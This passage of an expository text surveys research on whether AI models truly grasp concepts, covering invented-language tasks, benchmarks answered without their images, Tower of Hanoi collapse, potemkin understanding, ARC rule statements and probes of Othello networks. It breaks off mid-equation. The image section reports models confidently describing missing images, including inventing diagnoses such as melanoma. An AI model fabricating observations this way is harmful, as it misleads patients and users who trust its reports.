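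In the first task, the researchers gave the models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. They told the models to write a story either in ordinary English or in a new language that included those pairs. If the models only repeated the prompt, both instructions would produce similar text. The rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical English story, compared with 57% in the invented language. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference. So most of the models responded to the instruction, though a string of rare letter pairs need not mean anything.

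In another task, models had to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the researchers specified that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, all the models chose less closely related verbs, even though neighbouring words tend to be related.

The translation tasks are harder to pass by accident because they have answer keys. In one task, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second. The endings for the other tenses also change places, so copying an ending gives the wrong tense. The task has about 15 such rules, and some models produced the exact translation, which is practically impossible by chance.

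A second translation task had about 17 rules and used mainly numbers and punctuation marks, so the answer shared no characters with the prompt. Scores fell sharply. On a scale where 1 means the output closely matches the key, the median was 0.65 for Qwen with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that language models can follow abstract rules but remain strongly tied to familiar forms, and they do not claim that this amounts to human understanding. They also warn that a model can succeed on a benchmark that lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability it is meant to measure, because the familiar continuation in ordinary language is usually also the meaningful one.

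### Questions without their pictures

A model should need to see an image to answer questions about it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from such questions and found that leading models often described the missing images anyway. GPT-5 reported a normal chest X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke on a brain scan and, in answer to another question, the letters and digits of a Texas number plate. The researchers call an answer a mirage if it describes a non-existent image without expressing any uncertainty.

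One test consisted of 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, sent without the images or any mention that they were missing. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 produced mirages, answering as if they had seen an image, more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

The mirages were often alarming. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from medical images that were missing, 200 times for each of five image types, and told it in a note that there was one attachment. Most answers named a disease, and heart attacks and skin cancer were among the most common. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a model that behaves this way may report melanoma instead of asking for the photograph again.

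To find out how much the missing images affect benchmark results, the researchers defined a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of questions correctly on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images. Without the images, it still answered 43.8% correctly (456 of 1,042). Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without the images, was therefore 71%. Four models tested on six benchmarks kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images.

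The mirage score does not correct for guessing. With five options per question, random guessing would get 20% right, so a model with no information from the text would have a mirage score of about 33% here. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's score from 71% to 57%. The correction matters even more for yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would give a mirage score of 71% to a model that scores 70% with images.

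Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images, with about 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Guessing cannot explain this result, and the model could not see the X-rays, so the questions and answer options must contain patterns that give away many of the answers. These patterns are a shortcut like the source tag on the horse photographs, except that they are in the text instead of the picture.

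Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. On all three benchmarks they tried, its accuracy was lower than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five. They suggest that a model that behaves as if an image is present draws on associations that it does not use when told to guess. A simpler possibility is that the warning makes it more cautious. In either case, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions answerable without the image will miss some. MMMU-Pro's designers had already tried to remove questions that text-only models could answer.

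Their proposed repair, B-Clean, has three main steps and an optional one:

1. Run every model in the comparison without images.
2. Remove each question that any of them answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, and remove the further questions it can answer.
4. Test the original models, with images, on what remains.

The researchers applied it to three benchmarks, skipping the optional step. The table gives the number of questions and each model's accuracy, in percent, before and after.

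| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

These figures help show whether the models ignore images or the questions give away their answers. Every model had got the remaining questions wrong without the image, so a model that ignored images would mostly repeat its wrong answers and score very low. On MMMU-Pro the models scored 67% to 73%, so they must have been using the images. On MicroVQA they scored about as well as random guessing, so there is little sign that the images helped with those questions. Some questions in all three benchmarks do give away their answers, and the use of images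 varies by subject. Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images.

Cleaning removes good questions as well as leaky ones. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. The 77% of MicroVQA that it removed is therefore not the share of questions that leak. The remaining questions are also likely to be unusually hard or to have wrong answers in the key, so the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

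*CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when testing 15 openly available models on questions about diagrams from Wikipedia. Some models could name the things in a diagram nearly as well without seeing it, even though the researchers had tried to discard questions that a model could answer without the diagram. With the diagram, the models averaged 80.6% on naming things but 85.7% on the supposedly harder task of reasoning about them. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that models answer the reasoning questions partly from general knowledge.

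A larger drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model relies more on the images. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian medical examination questions with blanks. Gemini 2.0's accuracy fell by 2.4 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.6 and GPT-5-mini's by 8.5, while GPT-4o's fell by 27.9, from 83.2% to 55.3%. They see this as strong evidence that GPT-4o relied on the images, but they also report that much of its drop came from refusing to answer. Refusing is the right response when the image is blank, so those refusals don't show how much the model uses real images.

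Removing an image shows what a model can do with the text alone, but not what it does when it has both. A doctor who could guess a diagnosis from the patient's history might still look at the scan. As a better test, Felizzi and colleagues suggest substituting an image of a different disease. A model that uses the image should then change its answer or point out the conflict with the text.

### Puzzles that grow

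A general method, such as adding by carrying digits, should keep working as problems get larger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models this way, using steadily larger puzzles with the same rules.

The best known of their four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, one first moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the $n-1$ disks on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

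$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1,$$

which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 18.2% of the time with eight disks and almost never with nine. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became harder, although most were far from their length limits. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

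The models also failed at River Crossing, in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle takes only 11 moves with three pairs. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had little chance to learn from them. The researchers conclude that the models lack a general ability to solve such problems.

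*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes what the test measured, arguing that a long solution is not necessarily a difficult one because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. It reports that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would take more than 160,000 tokens even at five tokens a move, but the models in the original study were limited to 64,000.

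When revising their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that the limit cannot explain failures with eight disks, where the first mistake usually came around move 40. They also argue that the standard program is probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce it without understanding the puzzle. This objection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the models understood a method they could write down but not carry out.

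A more serious flaw was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. A model that recognised this would still have been marked wrong. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The models were already failing with three pairs, so the correction removes some of the failures but doesn't change the main result.

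Occasional slips could also look like a collapse, even if a model's skill at each move stays the same. If it has an independent 99% chance of getting each move right, its chance of finishing a puzzle with $n$ disks is $0.99^{2^n-1}$, which is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight. But a constant error rate does not explain all the results. It would mean that a model that typically makes its first mistake around move 40 slips about once in 40 moves and finishes the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, and Claude almost always finished it. Its mistakes must therefore have become more frequent as the puzzle grew, which suggests that it was losing track of the disks or changing its method.

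These models are also from early 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts their collapse with later models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but says the science of how they reason is far from settled.

### When people slip too

People who understand a subject can also fail altered questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It suggests that people sometimes answer the familiar question instead of the one they were asked, not that they cannot read.

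Researchers who want to show that models reason differently from people need to give people the same problems. Neither Mirzadeh and colleagues, who tested models on word problems, nor Shojaee and colleagues, who used puzzles, did this. Few people could write out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, though a careful person could check each move and correct any errors.

Random variation can also look like an effect of changing the wording. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, and a change in wording has no effect. It will still answer 9% of questions correctly in the original version and wrongly in the new one, because $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and another 9% wrongly in the original and correctly in the new one. A researcher who counts only the first group will find a weakness that does not exist. Asking the original questions twice shows how much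 the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

The kind of mistake is often more informative than the number of mistakes. An answer of 189 kiwis could be a slip in arithmetic. But two unrelated models both answered 185, and their working shows that they subtracted the small kiwis. They treated an irrelevant fact as relevant, which does not show that either was unable to add. A correct answer shows only that the remark about small kiwis did not mislead the model, and a different remark still might.

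For a hospital, it may not matter whether people make the same mistake. Patients' records contain many numbers that are irrelevant to the question, such as room numbers, old doses and dates of birth. If one of these can change the dose the network recommends, the network is unsafe to use unchecked.

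## Tests of whether a model has grasped a concept

A short exam can test a person's understanding because of the way people make mistakes. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands haiku can ask for a definition and an example, and will usually be satisfied if both are right. Exams in medicine and mathematics also use a few dozen questions to stand in for thousands. Developers now give language models many of the same exams, but models may make different mistakes from people.

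### Why a short exam works for people

People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each produces a pattern of mistakes. A pupil who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one poem is enough to reveal it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this observation to explain what an exam can show.

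Let $X$ be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function $f : X \to \{0,1\}$ that assigns 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the others. Exactly one interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have, and $F_l$ is the set that language models might have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of strings such that, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

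$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*.$$

Anyone who judges every string in $S$ correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation of the whole concept.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways. The table shows how someone with each interpretation would judge a definition and two poems. It also includes a fourth interpretation that no person has but a model might.

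| Interpretation | The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The middle line has eight syllables | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any three-line poem is a haiku | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A possible model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The definition of a haiku is a keystone set by itself because, among people, only someone with the correct interpretation accepts it. The 5-7-5 poem isn't a keystone set, because someone who thinks any three-line poem is a haiku also accepts it. The model accepts the definition but then accepts a poem with too many syllables as a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress a visiting empress. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation $f$ matches the correct interpretation $f^*$ on a keystone set but $f \neq f^*$.

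A keystone exam is therefore valid for models if $F_l = F_h$, that is, if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Mancoridis and colleagues also say that such exams are valid only if this is true, which is slightly too strong, because an exam might happen to catch a model's unusual misunderstandings too. But its designers would have no reason to expect this, since they chose the questions to catch people's mistakes.

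The same-distribution guarantee still covers further exam questions of the same kind. People need the assumption about misunderstandings only to conclude that the model can use the concept in other ways, which is usually why they give the exam.

### Defining a concept and using it

To find out whether models have potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly, using three tasks:

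- Classifying: deciding whether something is an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
- Generating: writing an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity".
- Editing: changing an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with a part missing.

The table gives the failure rates, which the researchers call potemkin rates.

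| Model | Classifying (1 = guessing) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The researchers doubled the classification error rates so that 1 equals guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong. An overall rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 27.5% of these questions wrong. The other two columns, for generating and editing, are ordinary error rates. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. But its corrected table halves all three columns, which wrongly reduces the failure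 rates for generating and editing to about 20%.

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly identified them as not rhyming. Other failures are harder to interpret. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for generating examples was about 71% in game theory but only 16% for psychological biases. One game-theory task was to construct a payoff table with nine cells, no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. A student who fully understood Pareto optimality could still need several attempts to construct such a table.

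In classification, the models did worst on psychological biases, getting about 35% of the questions wrong. They had to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, such as overestimating how much other people notice them. The majority opinion of three psychologists determined the correct answer. Experts can reasonably disagree about such posts, so some of these errors may not be misunderstandings.

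Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a longer exam, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Passing it made success on further examples only modestly more likely.

### Testing a model against itself

A model that misuses a concept might have a wrong but consistent idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, each model then judged whether each item it had produced was an example. If a model's misunderstanding were consistent, its judgments would always match its original classifications.

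On average, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases (the published score of 0.22 is on a doubled scale). The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and about 2% for two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. A contradiction may also result from a mistake in writing the example that the model identified when checking it, as with the ABAB verse, and a model can give consistent answers that are wrong.

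A second automatic test started from multiple-choice questions in MMLU. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and later graded the answers. It was also told to write versions of the answers with a subtle mistake, and it graded those too. In one case, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but did not agree with this answer when grading it.

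The models' grades differed from what they should have been about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because it doesn't count cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. That is true only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding. A model might also fail to insert a mistake, or it might reject a correct answer over a small flaw in the reasoning, since it was instructed to accept only completely correct answers. This may partly explain why o3-mini, which almost never contradicted itself on the first test, had a 33% error rate on the second.

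### Untested people and ageing models

Mancoridis and colleagues gave none of the three tasks to people, which is the most serious gap in the study. They argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. The LessWrong post's objection is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If that is common, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model's failure to apply one does not show that it misunderstands concepts in a way people don't.

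People can also do worse than researchers expect. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models everyday problems about cause and effect, and changed single words so that the right answer changed. Both groups failed in similar ways, and the people's accuracy was relatively low. The researchers tested a second group of 70 people to check whether people were just guessing or distracted.

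The formal definition has a related problem, because it treats a model as having one fixed interpretation that must match the correct one on every string. A single slip then counts as a failure to understand, so the tired doctor would have potemkin understanding of doses.

The seven models are also old, dating from 2024 or early 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), tested whether three small, openly available models could recognise what a character in a story knows, and whether they could use this to predict what the character will do. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed packet of mouldy crisps, a model should recognise that she doesn't know about the mould and predict that she will pay for the crisps.

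On one set of stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong one. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its score to 63.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from not using a mental state it could already recognise. On another benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.3 points higher on questions that required applying a mental state than on those that required recognising one, so the gap depends on the task as well as the model.

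### Comparing people's mistakes with models' mistakes

Researchers can study whether models misunderstand as people do by comparing their wrong answers. Much of this work uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because the solver draws the answer instead of choosing from a list, very many different wrong answers are possible.

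People nevertheless tend to make the same mistakes. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 of the puzzles to 260 people, who solved about 80% to 90% of them. People who got a puzzle wrong often produced the same incorrect grid, even when they had drawn it in different ways. This supports the assumption behind short exams, at least for puzzles of this kind.

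LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared people's mistakes on puzzles with those of models. They had a language model edit a few lines of a short program that solves a puzzle correctly, to try to reproduce a particular wrong answer. After setting aside answers that looked like procedural mistakes, they could reproduce 49% of people's wrong answers this way. The figure was 52% to 63% for GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort and for Qwen3.5-27B.

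In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. A frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Choosing the wrong attribute was the most common kind of mistake for both people and models, and both tended to use rules simpler than the correct one. Programs that reproduce the wrong answers show that a simple wrong rule could have produced them, but not that the solver used it. About half of people's mistakes remain unexplained.

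However, different puzzles were difficult for people and for models. The rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. A designer who chooses questions that people often get wrong may therefore leave out many that a model would get wrong, even if their mistakes look similar.

### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

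A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the rule the designer had in mind. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both performance (producing the correct grid) and competence (the ability to find such rules). They asked models to state their rule as well as draw the answer, using ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

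The researchers sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 stated the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid, and it relied on numbers that were an arbitrary code used to present the coloured grids as text.

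The table shows how often each model drew the correct grid and how often it stated the intended rule, as percentages of all 480 puzzles. The models could write and run Python code. The figures for rules in text combine the published rates for correct and incorrect grids.

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
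| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, drew the correct grid 73% of the time. o3 did slightly better when it read the puzzles as text, but about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended idea or did not fit the examples. The figure for people was 7%, or 9% excluding rules too unclear to classify. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates the models' competence on puzzles given as text.

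With images, by contrast, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid. They frequently misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so a low score for images partly reflects poor visual perception. A hospital that looked only at the final answers could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's understanding.

The result for text does not hold for every model. Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it drew a correct grid, partly because it sometimes drew the right grid in the wrong format. Accepting other formats raises its grid accuracy to 59.2%, which is still close to its 57.5% accuracy in stating the rule.

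The comparison with people is also uneven. Nobody collected rules from people who drew incorrect grids, and nobody has tested what rules people would find if they read the puzzles as rows of digits, where they might also notice patterns in the numbers. Beger and colleagues accept this, but say they are challenging the claim that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. They therefore judge a model's rules by how closely they resemble people's. A rule that fits every example is not in itself a mistake, and scientists sometimes want a model to find an unfamiliar pattern.

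### Ten inputs for each puzzle

A model may produce one correct grid by luck, or by using a rule that works only for some inputs. ConceptARC-100, introduced in *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026), therefore has ten test inputs for each of its 1,600 puzzles. A program builds each puzzle from a layout, a way of selecting objects, and an operation to perform on them. For example, the layout might be a yellow rectangle with red markers around and inside it, and the rule might be to turn everything inside the rectangle green. Selecting the objects above the rectangle instead gives a puzzle about a different concept.

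Each model received three worked examples per puzzle. The best openly available model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test inputs right. It did best on puzzles about centres (83%) and worst on those about counting (33%). It solved at least one of the ten test inputs in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

The last figure looks like evidence that the model rarely found the rule, but it is much higher than chance would produce. If the model had an independent 63.5% chance on every input, it would solve all ten only

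$$0.635^{10} \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1% of the time. It would also almost never fail all ten, which it did on 6.8% of the puzzles. So its successes and failures cluster by puzzle. Differences between the 16 concepts explain only a little of this. If every puzzle about a concept were equally difficult, the model would solve all ten inputs in about 4% of puzzles.

This clustering suggests that the model found a general rule for some puzzles and not for others. It does not show the exact share of puzzles in each group, because a model can use the right rule and still make a mistake in drawing a grid. With a 10% chance of a mistake on each input, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Some puzzles may also have grids that are easier to draw. A model can also get all ten right without a general rule, because inputs from the same program can share a feature that lets a shortcut succeed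 on all of them.

For the 70% of puzzles on which the model solved some inputs but not all, its mistakes would help distinguish a wrong rule from slips. A wrong rule should fail on a particular kind of input, such as those where the rightmost shape is not the least common one, while slips should be more scattered.

Mondorf and colleagues checked all the puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. In 68.9% of the puzzles, at least one model answered each test input correctly, so impossible questions did not cause most of the failures. They also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. It solved all ten inputs in 2% of cases with three examples per puzzle, and in 58.3% with 24. With only three, it had evidently learned rules that worked only part of the time.

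The researchers also examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the three examples. They measured how often a puzzle's internal state was closer to that of another puzzle with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring, than to that of a puzzle with a different operation. The figure reached 73.4% in a later layer, compared with 50% by chance and 64.5% for puzzles about the same ConceptARC concept. The same-operation figure fell only to 71.6% when they compared puzzles that looked alike, so visible similarity explains little of the grouping.

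The model therefore appears to group puzzles more by the action they require than by concepts such as "inside". This evidence is correlational, as Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge. To show that the model uses these groupings, researchers would need to alter its internal states and check whether its answers change.

### Whether a stated rule is the rule used

A model's statement of a rule is weak evidence that it has grasped the concept if it could have remembered the rule. Definitions of a haiku are in many books, for example, which may explain why Mancoridis and colleagues found that models could define concepts far more reliably than they could use them. Stating the rule for an unfamiliar puzzle is better evidence, because the model has to work it out. The puzzles in ConceptARC have been public since 2023, though, so some models may have seen them in training.

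Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's grid matched its stated rule, and found that it did in more than 90% of cases, for both text and images. So the rules were usually related to the answers. But the check must have been fairly lenient, because o3 often stated the intended rule for an image and drew an incorrect grid. More importantly, several rules can produce the same grid. If the least common shape is also the rightmost, a model could choose it by position but say it chose the least common shape, and its grid would still match its stated rule.

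The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran each of 48 puzzles three times, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. Some of this variation may come from inconsistent classification, since pairs of human judges agreed on only about 85% of rules. Even so, a rule stated in one attempt describes that attempt better than it describes how the model usually solves the puzzle.

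A stronger test would use new inputs on which the stated rule and its likely alternatives give different answers. In the colouring puzzle, the least common shape would appear on the left, and a model that used its stated rule would still colour that shape red. ConceptARC-100's programs could generate many such inputs, but Mondorf and colleagues scored only the grids. Beger and colleagues collected rules but had only three test inputs for each set of examples. Similarly, a hospital could test a network whose stated rule bases doses on weight by using records of heavy children and light adults, for whom weight and age point to different doses.

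## Looking inside the network for a model of the task

If two networks give the same answer to every question, testing their answers cannot show whether they use the same method. Addition modulo 113, for example, has only 12,769 possible questions, so a tester could ask them all. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that networks can learn different methods for such sums, which they called "clock" and "pizza". A network that had mastered either method would answer every question correctly.

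As with the two programs that add three-digit numbers, such a difference matters only for questions outside the test. Some tests are so easy to pass that they reveal very little. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random, with no record of the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

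Internal evidence can help by showing what a network computes on the way to an answer. The methods below look for an internal model that the network uses to produce its answers, whereas heatmaps locate the relevant parts of an input.

### Reading a network's activity with a probe

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to see what information they contain. The procedure has four steps:

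1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activations at one layer.
2. Label each input with the fact of interest, such as whether a square on a game board is empty.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the activations, leaving the network unchanged.
4. Test the probe on new inputs, and compare it with a probe trained on a network with random weights.

The comparison is necessary because even a random network preserves some information about its input, and a powerful probe may compute the rest itself.

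In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes on a network trained on Othello, a game in which players trap and flip each other's discs on an eight-by-eight board. The network learned to predict moves from 20 million randomly generated legal games, given only as lists of moves, with no rules or picture of the board. Its preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers then trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

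A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, misjudged at least 20% of the squares, little better than the 27% for a network with random weights. A more flexible probe misjudged only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% for the random network. The trained network's activations therefore encoded almost the whole board state.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because it was trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, while the network recorded whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Since the players alternate, the same activity means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared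 with 75% for one trained on colours. A failed probe can therefore mean that the researchers chose the wrong variable.

A successful probe can mislead too, because information may be present in a network without affecting its answers. Someone could tell from a doctor's accent where she grew up, but her accent plays no part in her diagnoses. Similarly, Mondorf and colleagues found groupings inside a model solving ConceptARC-100 puzzles, but this doesn't show that the groupings affect the model's answers.

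### Changing the internal state

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can change it and see whether the output changes as expected. Li and colleagues chose one square in each of 1,000 Othello positions and edited the network's activations until the probe reported a different state for that square. If $x$ is the list of activations, each small step of the edit was

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

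where $p(x)$ is the board that the probe reports, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. This is the same procedure as in training, except that it adjusts activations instead of weights. The researchers then let the remaining layers finish the calculation.

If the altered board allowed $N$ legal moves, the researchers took the network's $N$ most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the edited cases had no errors. The edits worked even better on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors. This is strong evidence that the network used its record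 of the board to choose moves, including in positions unlike any in its training.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a single list of numbers, taken from the linear probe, to the activations at each layer. These edits produced an average of 0.10 errors.

They also found that the network's record of the board did not fully explain its moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board. As the board fills up, the empty squares are more likely to all be legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Yet editing the record of the board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network seems to have used both its record of the board and some simpler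 rules.

### The method behind modular addition

Researchers understand the network for addition modulo 113 in more detail than the Othello network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer does these sums by treating numbers as rotations around a circle. This explains why Freeborn found only a few regular waves in his network's scores. The method, which Zhong and colleagues later named the clock, has three steps.

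1. The network represents $a$ by $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for $b$. Here $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$, and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It adds the two rotations using the standard identities
$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b),$$
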